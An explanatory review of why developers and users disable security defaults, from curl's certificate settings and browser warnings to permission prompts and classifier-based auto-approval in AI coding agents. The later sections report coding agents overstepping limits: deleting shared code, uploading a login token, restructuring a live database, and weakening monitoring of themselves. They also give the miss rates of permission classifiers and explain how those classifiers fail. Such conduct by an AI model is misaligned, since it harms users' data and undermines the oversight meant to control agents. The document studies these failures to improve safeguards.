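AI coding assistants learned partly from the same public code and forum answers, so we might expect them to suggest `verify=False` to a developer who wants to remove a certificate error. We cannot infer how often they do from figures from 2017. An assistant may have learned the warnings along with the bad code, and one that can run programs may be able to find and test the proper fix. Researchers could measure the rate by giving assistants the same certificate error many times and counting how often the finished code leaves the check off. They would also need to record whether the assistant told the developer, because a developer who isn't told and doesn't read the code has not knowingly turned the check off.

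### Is curl's interface to blame?

For *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested programs that make encrypted connections outside a browser, including banking apps, payment libraries and online shopping carts. They posed as the server, presented false certificates, and examined the code of programs that accepted them to find out why. They blamed most of the failures on confusing interfaces and called curl's "almost perversely bad".

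Curl had two settings for the check. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER`, which was either on or off, controlled whether a trusted authority must have signed the certificate. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` took a number and controlled whether the certificate must carry the right server name. The default, 2, required the right name, while 1 required only that the certificate contain some name. PHP, a language that many websites use, converts `true` to 1 when a function expects a number, so a developer who wrote `true` to make sure the name check was on weakened it instead.

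Amazon's payment library for PHP set the certificate name check to `true`, which broke the check. An attacker with a valid certificate for any domain could have intercepted customers' payment details. PayPal made the same mistake in April 2012, when it updated a library it had shipped with both certificate checks off. The new version set both to `true`, so the name check still didn't work.

Stenberg (2012), in a mailing-list post with the same title as the paper, complained that the researchers had published this criticism without sending a bug report or a suggested fix. That December, curl began rejecting the value 1 and keeping the safe default, so programs with the `true` mistake became safe when they ran with the new version. In 2019 curl made 1 mean the same as 2.

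Stenberg's GitHub searches, published on daniel.haxx.se, show that developers kept turning the checks off, and he concludes that the interface was not the cause. But he searched for `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` set to `FALSE` or 0. That setting was always a plain on/off switch, and a developer who writes `FALSE` is not trying to turn it on. The searches therefore count people who disabled the check explicitly and cannot show how many had disabled a check by mistake because of the interface flaw that curl removed.

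The 2012 paper also contains evidence for Stenberg's view. It describes three Amazon and PayPal libraries with the `true` mistake, but lists more than a dozen payment modules for online shops that turned certificate checks off outright. Georgiev and colleagues write that disabling the check seems to be developers' "preferred solution to any problem with SSL libraries". In other programs they found, the developers had disabled nothing, but the underlying library did not check certificates. Python's documentation warned about this in a bright pink box, but developers still used the library for sensitive connections.

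Georgiev and colleagues chose programs that handled sensitive data rather than a random sample, so their cases cannot show which kind of failure was most common. They do show that a confusing setting can lead a developer who is trying to be careful to switch off a check by mistake. Curl's fix addressed this, but a clearer interface does little to stop someone who wants the check off.

### Five causes and the evidence for them

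The best-supported cause is that the protection blocks legitimate work. Developers describe this in interviews, administrators see legitimate requests denied, and web developers who try to write a strict Content Security Policy find that it breaks their own pages. The rates at which developers switch protections off also fit this explanation, since Android developers lifted the block on HTTP far more often than they lifted a restriction that rarely affects finished apps. But most of these studies start with people who had already weakened a protection, and leave out those who hit the same error and fixed it properly. The 38.1% figure for access problems is an exception, because it is based on both good and bad fixes.

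The correct fix also often takes more effort than switching the protection off. Stenberg estimates that almost every failed certificate check has a proper fix, which is "usually a little more work". One of the developers interviewed in 2013 wanted to let people connect to blogs with self-signed certificates. Android had no ready-made warning to show them, so the developer found it "a lot easier" to accept every certificate, which put all of the app's users at risk. Of these studies, only the experiment by Shen and colleagues made the correct fix easier to find and measured the effect. Its result is striking, but it comes from 20 people, and nobody has repeated it with certificate checks.

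Developers sometimes switch off a protection because a third party demands it. One developer told Fahl and colleagues that many customers used self-signed certificates for their login systems, so the app had to accept them. Advertising companies also told Android developers to allow HTTP. Such demands certainly exist, but we can't be sure they account for many opt-outs, since most of the Android apps that allowed HTTP had no detected library that requested it.

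Temporary changes that nobody undoes are a well-documented cause of broken certificate checks. The five developers who admitted to leaving such changes in place are one source of evidence, and the servers that apps contact are another. In the 2012 scan, 97.1% of the servers contacted by the 1,074 vulnerable apps had valid certificates. The normal check would have passed, so most of these apps gained nothing from having it off. Forgotten test code would leave this pattern, but so would a pasted snippet or a careless library, and the figure does not show which was responsible. Georgiev and colleagues suspected forgotten test code in the Android app of Chase, a large American bank. The app skipped the check, and its code called the proper one only where the call could never run. Protective changes can be less durable, and several operators in Dietrich and colleagues' survey described security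 improvements that someone later reversed.

The evidence is thinnest for the idea that people loosen protections because someone else bears the harm. None of these studies compared people who would suffer the loss themselves with people who would not. The idea does fit the incentives, since the developer of an insecure app gets a working product while its users lose their passwords. Attacks are also rare enough that many people never see a consequence. Of the 221 operators, 196 recognised at least one specific misconfiguration as their own, but only 68 said that one had led to a security incident. However, most of the developers interviewed in 2013 wanted to protect their users once they understood the danger. One did decide on the users' behalf, explaining that the insecure connection sent only the phone's model and its unique identification number, "but that's not a security concern".

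## Which design changes lower the opt-out rate?

If people switch protections off mainly because they block legitimate work and the proper fix takes longer, a better design should lower the opt-out rate. Few researchers have tested this by giving two groups the same protection with different off switches. Most experiments instead measure how often people proceed past a warning.

### Warnings that come with the fix

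The tool that Shen and colleagues gave to administrators reduced insecure fixes by listing the safe ones. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, tried something similar with programmers. They modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library that offers both broken and sound methods, so that code using a weak method still ran but printed a warning in red. The warning showed the line responsible, the risk, a safer line of code to use instead and how to turn the warning off.

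The researchers randomly assigned Python developers to the original or the modified library, and 53 completed the study with usable answers. Each developer had two tasks: one was to encrypt some text, and the other was to create an encryption key and store it in a password-protected file. With the original library, 26.9% of the solutions were secure, and 50.7% were with the modified one.

Those figures include many solutions that the warning did not cover, so a narrower comparison is more useful. Developers secured eight of the 11 solutions that triggered the warning. In the group without the warning, only one of the 22 solutions that would have triggered it ended up secure. Three of the eight fixes used the suggested code unchanged, and the other five used a different safe setting. Of the three solutions that stayed insecure, two came from developers who ignored the warning and one from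 a developer who tried to suppress it.

The dropout rate was higher in the group given the modified library, where 90 of 115 people gave up, compared with 34 of 62 in the other group. Only five of those 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings can't explain most of the dropouts, but the people who finished may still have differed between the groups. The developers also saw the warning at most twice, too few times to learn to ignore it. Because PyCrypto never blocked the weak methods, the experiment measured how many people accept advice rather than how many override a protective default.

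The modified library's message followed guidelines written for warnings to ordinary computer users. In *Listen to Developers!*, Gorski, Acar and colleagues (2020) later held focus groups with 25 professional developers to find out what they would want in such a message.

### Browser warnings

Browser makers have studied warnings on a far larger scale. When a site's certificate fails the browser's check, the browser shows a full-page warning. The user can usually click through it, which creates an exception for that site only. Browsers show similar pages for sites that spread malware and for phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used telemetry from Firefox and Chrome to count how people responded to more than 25 million of these warnings.

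| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |

Getting past a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained the gap in the first row, because Chrome users clicked through malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users did, even though those warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. Of the Firefox users who had made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people may decide once and then click as many times as they need to.

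Part of the gap arises because the figures count warnings, not people. By default, Firefox remembered an exception permanently, while Chrome asked again every time. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site but clicks through to another on nine visits. The same behavior produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also had a list of important sites, such as Google and PayPal, whose certificate warnings users could not override, and the count excluded those warnings. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this exclusion could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers.

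Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. The old page had a technical paragraph and two buttons that looked equally important. The new page had short, plain text and a bright blue button for leaving the site. The link for continuing to the site was gray and appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested the change in 2014 by showing different warnings to randomly chosen users of pre-release Chrome.

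| Version of the warning | Share of warnings that users heeded |
|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all of the increase in people heeding the warning came from its new layout rather than its rewritten text. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. The new text did help people understand the threat slightly better. In a survey with two possible answers, 49.2% of those who read it correctly identified what might happen, up from 37.7% for the old text. But guessing would have scored about 50%, so most people who turned back probably did so without knowing why.

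The telemetry could not distinguish real attacks from misconfigured sites, and most certificate warnings are probably false alarms. It also counted users as heeding the warning if they missed the gray link and opened the site in another browser, though the researchers looked for complaints from such users and found none. An earlier experiment by Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, covering 130,754 warnings, had tested pictures, extra steps and styling separately. From that work and the 2013 data, the Chrome team estimated that hiding the unsafe choice had an effect of between 2% and 15%, depending on how awkward the extra step was.

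Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) reported in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that better designs had raised the share of warnings people heed, but they thought it could still be higher.

### How long an exception lasts

Chrome used to forget a user's exceptions to security warnings whenever it restarted. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies for remembering exceptions and recorded about 1.6 million warnings. They measured the share of warnings that users heeded and the "regret rate", which is how often someone who had overridden a warning heeded it when it came back.

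| Chrome remembers the exception for | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

The first column could rise as exceptions last longer even if nobody became more careful. Suppose that under the session policy users see 100 warnings, heed 56 and override 44. If remembering exceptions for longer removes 25 repeats of warnings that the same people have already overridden, they will heed 56 of the remaining 75, or 75%. That would account for the whole difference between one session and three months. Longer exceptions mean people see fewer pointless warnings, which may make them take the others more seriously. But someone who has let in an attacker by mistake also stays exposed for longer, as the second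 column shows.

In September 2015, Google set Chrome's certificate exceptions to last one week. Chrome cancels an exception early if the site later presents a valid certificate.

Developers' exceptions to security defaults rarely have an end date. A `verify=False` added for an afternoon's testing stays in the code until someone removes it, and nothing in the running program shows that it is there. An expiry date or a regular reminder might catch forgotten test code, but these studies tested neither. The closest evidence comes from Fahl and colleagues, who emailed warnings to the developers of vulnerable apps. Most had not fixed their apps three months later, but there was no group of unwarned developers for comparison.

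### Vista's prompts and approval fatigue

Before Windows Vista, released in 2007, most people used Windows accounts with full administrator rights, so any program they started could change anything. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), a protective default that dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve before a program could change the system, and many people hated it.

Showing Windows Vista users fewer security prompts did not make them refuse a larger share of them. *User Account Control*, a 2008 post by Fathi, the Microsoft executive in charge of the core of Windows, reports that the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. Over a similar period, the share of prompts that home users with administrator accounts approved went from 89% in Vista to 91% after its first major update.

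Someone who installs only legitimate software and considers every prompt carefully should still approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. The same applies to Claude Code, whose users also approve nearly all of its permission prompts. Fathi's better evidence is a laboratory study in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. With designs that Microsoft was testing for Windows 7, 83% could explain the prompt.

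Approval fatigue is what psychologists call habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps repeating. Weinberger and Felt describe a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues in which people processed a security message less after seeing it just once, and much less after thirteen times. Habits formed on harmless notifications can also carry over to security warnings people have never seen.

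*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured habituation outside the laboratory. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Some always saw the same design, while others saw one that kept changing. Both groups heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower among those who saw changing warnings. At the end, nearly 80% of that group were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of the other group, according to an article by Temple University's Fox School of Business. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes as well.

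Another approach is to make people pause. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments on dialogs that draw the eye to the most important information. Some designs only changed the dialog's appearance, while others briefly blocked the risky choice. *Harder to Ignore?* describes an experiment in which participants answered the same pop-up until they were used to it, and the researchers then changed its text to see who noticed. Felt and colleagues cite the group's work as evidence that small hurdles lead people to make better decisions about installing software. A delay that people meet dozens of times a day could also lead them to turn off the whole protection, which a short experiment would not detect.

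The browser data fit the same pattern. The most common certificate error in Chrome was an untrusted issuer, and users clicked through 81.8% of those warnings, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they clicked through 57.4% and took longer to decide.

### What Windows 7 changed

User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista could only be on or off, so users tired of its prompts had to turn it off entirely. Windows 7 offered four settings. By default, it prompted users only when a program tried to change the system, not when they changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* also lists prompts that the company merged or removed, such as the separate ones for downloading and running an installer. Microsoft claimed that users would see 29% fewer prompts (Computerworld, *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft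 claims*).

Microsoft compared the two settings on testers of an early version. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* (2009) reported that testers became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session. They saw more than two in one session in 6.7 with the stricter setting and one in 24 with the new default. Microsoft's anti-malware tool found no meaningful difference in infections between the groups.

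DeVaan did not give the size of the groups or the number of infections, and malware is uncommon enough that a small trial could easily miss a real difference. Still, the result suggests that many of the extra prompts were not protecting anyone. DeVaan also argued that prompts do little against malware that is already running, since clever malware avoids actions that trigger them. Readers pointed out that in the test version, a program could turn UAC off without causing a prompt. They wanted Windows to show a prompt before any change to that setting, which would have added very few prompts.

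The prompts may have had their greatest effect on the companies that write Windows software. In Vista's first months, 775,312 different programs and tasks triggered a prompt, often because their developers had assumed that every user was an administrator. By August 2008 the number had fallen to 168,149. Fathi credits software makers with rewriting their programs to run without administrator rights, although part of the fall probably came from people installing less software as their computers aged. Annoyed customers gave those companies a reason to fix their programs, and each fix gave users one less reason to switch UAC off.

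### Frightening names and narrow exceptions

A designer can also keep the off switch but give it an alarming name or make it affect as little as possible. The programming language Rust does both. Its compiler checks that a program handles memory safely, which prevents a large class of security flaws. The compiler can't check some operations, such as calling a library written in C, so the programmer has to put them inside a block marked `unsafe`. The usual checks still apply to everything else, and a reviewer can find every exception by searching for that word.

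The Rust Foundation reported in 2024 that about 19% of the packages with significant code in Rust's public registry used `unsafe`, and that 34% directly called another package that did. Most of the uses were calls to code in other languages. A package counts even if it has one `unsafe` block among thousands of lines, so the share of code inside these blocks is much smaller.

We can't tell whether the name of Rust's `unsafe` block or its narrow scope lowers the opt-out rate. Rust has always had both, and nobody has tested the same block with a neutral name. Many uses would also be unavoidable whatever the keyword was called.

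Evidence suggests that a warning in the name of a risky option does little when that option is the easiest way to make something work. Content Security Policy's `'unsafe-inline'` contains the word "unsafe", but about nine in ten of the policies that restrict scripts include it. The full name of curl's `-k` is `--insecure`, but many people copy the short form without knowing what it means.

Developers tend not to use narrow exceptions when a blanket switch is also available. Most Android developers who re-allowed HTTP did so for all connections, and few iPhone developers used the finer exceptions to App Transport Security. A blanket switch takes one line, and the developer doesn't have to know which servers are causing the trouble. Rust has no such switch for turning off the compiler's memory checks across a whole program. That may explain more of Rust's opt-out rate than the scope or name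 of its `unsafe` blocks, but it also means we can't tell from Rust how many programmers would have used a blanket switch.

### Gates, and reasons that nobody checks

Some safeguards leave the user no choice. A website can tell browsers never to let visitors override its certificate warnings. Warnings of this kind, including those for sites on Chrome's built-in list, made up 20% of the certificate warnings that Chrome users saw in 2013, compared with 1% in Firefox. Their opt-out rate is zero, as it is for SELinux among Android app developers. Microsoft achieved something similar for its consumer accounts by locking out anyone who did not register a second login factor. The drawback is that people with a legitimate reason to proceed have to wait for someone else to fix the problem.

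GitHub uses a softer version to keep passwords and access keys out of public code. Since 2024 it has by default blocked uploads to public repositories when they contain a secret in a format it recognises. The developer can go ahead after choosing one of three reasons: the secret is used only in tests, it is a false alarm, or they will fix it later. GitHub records the bypass so the project's administrators can follow it up. Organisations can also require a colleague's approval, so that developers can't bypass the block on their own.

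Any bypass rate for this feature would need to be broken down by the reason developers give. If most report false alarms, GitHub should improve its detection. If most promise to fix the problem later, they are knowingly publishing working secrets, and the block is failing. The answers are not very reliable, because all three let the upload through and nobody has to verify them. Having to choose one might make some developers remove the secret, but only a trial with and without the question would show how many.

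Apple's experience with App Transport Security is discouraging, since developers could usually switch it off with a weak justification. Even a review that examines submissions can miss most of the problems, as Google Play's screening did with the researchers' test apps.

### The evidence for each design factor

In the table, "experiment" means that people were randomly assigned to different designs, and "comparison" means that the groups or products compared may also differ in other ways. "Conjecture" means that the idea is plausible but nobody has tested it on an off switch.

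| Design factor | Best evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Hiding the way through and highlighting the safe choice raised the share of Chrome warnings heeded from about 31% to 58% (Felt and colleagues). Extra clicks alone did much less. | Experiment |
| Scope of the switch | Android and iPhone developers mostly chose a blanket switch when a narrower one was available. Narrow exceptions may work better where there is no blanket switch, as in Rust. | Comparison for the first point, conjecture for the second |
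| Name | `'unsafe-inline'` appears in about nine in ten policies that restrict scripts, despite its name. | Comparison |
| Duration | Remembering an exception for a week instead of one session raised the share of warnings heeded from 56% to 70%, possibly just by removing repeats (Weinberger and Felt). | Experiment |
| Visibility afterwards | 21 of 78 developers fixed their apps after an email about the flaw, with no unwarned group for comparison. | Conjecture |
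| Gate | No app developer can switch off SELinux on Android, but Google Play's screening accepted 16 of 18 unsafe test apps. | Comparison |
| Ease of the correct fix | Developers secured 8 of 11 solutions after a warning with a suggested fix, against 1 of 22 without it (Gorski and colleagues). Insecure fixes by administrators fell from 44% to 2% with a tool that listed the safe options. | Experiment, in two small studies |

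## How often do users of AI coding agents switch off permission prompts?

Like Windows Vista, AI coding agents ask users to approve risky actions. A busy developer may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. By June 2026, most Claude Code users had switched off at least some of them. Nearly all the usage data come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code.

### What the agent does and why it asks

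A developer gives a coding agent a task in plain words, such as fixing a failing test. The AI model behind the agent reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs the test, reads the result and repeats these steps until the test passes. The agent does much of this through shell commands, which are text instructions that the computer carries out with the developer's access rights. For example, `npm test` runs a project's tests, and `rm -rf` followed by a folder's name deletes the folder and everything in it.

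Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might run a harmful command. It may go further than the user wanted, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. When Anthropic wrote the post, it had not seen an agent pursue its own goal in practice. Its internal log did include cases where an agent, overeager to carry out a task, deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster, or tried to restructure a live database.

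Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command. Users could avoid the prompts in three main ways. They could write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets certain commands run without a prompt. They could choose "don't ask again" when a prompt appeared. Or they could start the agent in bypass mode with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off all but a few prompts. Rules that forbid a command still apply in bypass mode.

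An allow-rule can exempt one command from permission prompts or switch off nearly all of them. The rule `Bash(npm test)` covers a single command, while `Bash(python:*)` covers any command that starts with `python`. Because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to another computer, someone who writes the second rule to avoid a few prompts has allowed the agent to do practically everything without asking.

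### Claude Code's figures for June 2026

Anthropic published five figures in August 2026, each with a different denominator.

| Figure | Share of what | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | Permission prompts | Share of answers, not an opt-out rate |
| 39% rejected | Plans that the agent submitted for approval | Share of answers |
| 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands | Active command-line users | Rate over the exposed population, including narrow rules |
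| 62% had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" for shell commands | Users | Share that have ever switched off |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | Share of use |

Most users who wrote allow-rules appear to have written a broad one. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for Python, Node or similar tools that can run any code. The wording suggests these are shares of all active command-line users, in which case 97% of those who had written a rule had a broad one. If they are shares of only the users who had written rules, about 24% of active users had a broad rule.

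The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some growth would be normal even if nobody's habits changed, because a rule stays in the settings file until someone removes it.

The 25% of sessions that started in bypass mode probably varied widely in risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises developers to skip permissions only in isolated environments. One commenter on *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a forum post from January 2026, does this in a container that holds nothing else of value. Another also complains about constant prompts but approves them by hand without looking closely. Anthropic's figures would count only the first as having switched the protection off, although the second may be in more danger.

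As with Vista's prompts, the high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible. The company argues that users pay less attention to commands than to plans, since they reject 39% of plans. But users also reject plans to ask for changes, so a high rejection rate is normal for plans. The earlier engineering post put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of prompts users refused fell from 7% to 3%, perhaps because the agent was proposing fewer bad commands or because users were reading less carefully.

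### Auto-approval grows with experience

People who have used Claude Code more use full auto-approval more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions. The share rose gradually to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

The study came out in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before then, so some of the rise may reflect who kept using it rather than individuals changing their habits. Anthropic also suggests that some users had never liked the default and only later changed it.

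Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who have turned off prompts can correct the agent only by interrupting it, while those who still see prompts can refuse one instead. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or excessive (17%). Interrupting is a poor defence against a destructive command, which may finish before the user reacts.

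### Other agents and public settings files

No comparable usage figures seem to be public for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or for the coding tool Cursor. The closest substitute is a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Most used several agents, with 79% using Claude Code, 59% GitHub Copilot and 50% Codex. The survey covered seven kinds of action, and 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

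Developers who checked the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about its actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

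In the same survey, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. At most 37% worked without such a requirement, since some of them may just not have ticked the box. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission.

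*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user complaints about agents and files, and 80 of them involved users who had turned on automatic approval. In 31 complaints, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Because these are counts of complaints, they do not show how many people use automatic approval or whether it makes trouble more likely.

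Public code is a poor source for estimating how often users switch off permission prompts. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public repositories with files that configure coding agents. Its search for permission settings found only 31 genuine matches, a rate of under 1% that the study treats as a rough indication. Claude Code users can keep their allow-rules in a private settings file in their home folder, which a search of public code would miss. Claude Code also ignores an instruction to start in bypass mode if it comes from a project's own settings, according to Anthropic's documentation. A developer who downloads someone else's project therefore does not unknowingly start in bypass mode, whereas many Android developers unknowingly allowed HTTP by copying a line that permitted it.

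Many developers write rules for the agent in a text file called CLAUDE.md, such as an order never to commit passwords. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied 481 of these public files and found that Claude Code had built-in controls matching only about 4% to 16% of the security rules. The rest depend on the model following the instruction. These developers may believe that a protection is on when it is not, even though they have not switched anything off.

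### Replacing the prompt with a second model

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to address the constant permission prompts in Claude Code. A second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. The agent can usually read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Shell commands and requests to other computers generally go to the classifier, which makes a quick judgement first and then reasons at more length about anything that looks suspicious. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

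The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of web pages and files the agent has opened. The agent therefore cannot win approval for a command by arguing for it, and instructions planted on a web page cannot reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs, such as whether a job the agent is trying to cancel on a shared computer is the one the user meant.

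By default, the classifier blocks sending passwords to outside services, destroying files that existed before the session, and using command options that turn off a safety check. The documentation gives `--insecure`, familiar from curl, as an example. An agent in auto mode that runs into a certificate error should therefore not be able to get past it by turning off certificate checking, as many people do, unless the user has specifically approved that. The classifier also forbids agents to change their own permissions. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

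In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

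In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but had taken something the user said as permission. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement on bypass mode but "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The 52 cases cannot show how auto mode compares with human review, because Anthropic found some of them by looking for actions that an employee had refused.

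### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic also compared the classifier with its 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's requests. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share of testers who refused fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, some of the decline could come from differences between people who saw many prompts and people who saw few.

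People were also a weak backup for the classifier. The testers had stopped six of the 116 commands the classifier let through. Asking a person about every command the classifier approved would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts might be more alert, but this experiment did not test that.

The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction, but the study's more serious limit is that it covered only one kind of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan asked 113 Americans outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

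This is more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped, though the two studies differed greatly in design. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, and the prompts described in plain words what the assistant would do, such as post publicly that they were travelling. Unwanted actions were also common, so participants had reason to stay alert. They may also have refused some actions out of personal taste, not because they saw danger. Still, the result suggests that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. People may do much better with a few clear questions than with a long series of shell commands.

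Asking users fewer questions did not by itself improve protection in Yan's experiment. When a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, people blocked 53.9% of the unwanted ones. A third group wrote standing rules for four categories of action, such as spending money, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Few allowed a whole category in advance, while roughly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written an allow-rule. Someone who faces hundreds of prompts has a much stronger reason to write one.

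### Harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model rated each one on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

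These rates are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic has not published how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. Suppose that six of 1,000 manual sessions and six of 1,000 auto mode sessions involve serious harm. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. The comparison is reliable only if the systems flagged both kinds of session at similar rates, which they may have done.

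The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis, which may leave out many companies with sensitive code. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more careful or given the agent different work. "Manual approval" may include sessions in which a broad allow-rule let most commands through without a prompt, so some of the harm in that group may have come from commands that no person had reviewed. The results would then accurately describe how people used the prompts, but would not show that reading them fails to prevent harm.

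### Outside tests of automatic review

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues published *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, which reported less favorable results for the automatic checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They gave each agent 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and defined in advance what the agent was allowed to change. They then counted the forbidden actions each check approved and the permitted actions it blocked.

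| Agent | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of the checks could tell the two kinds of action apart. The main reason was that the user's request left out the limits. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of projects without saying to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the check approved it. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

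When the researchers added the missing rule to the request and ran the same 132 actions through the checks again, each product wrongly approved between 8% and 26% of them, down from between 67% and 92%. The checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the researchers reran all the tasks with the rules stated, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action.

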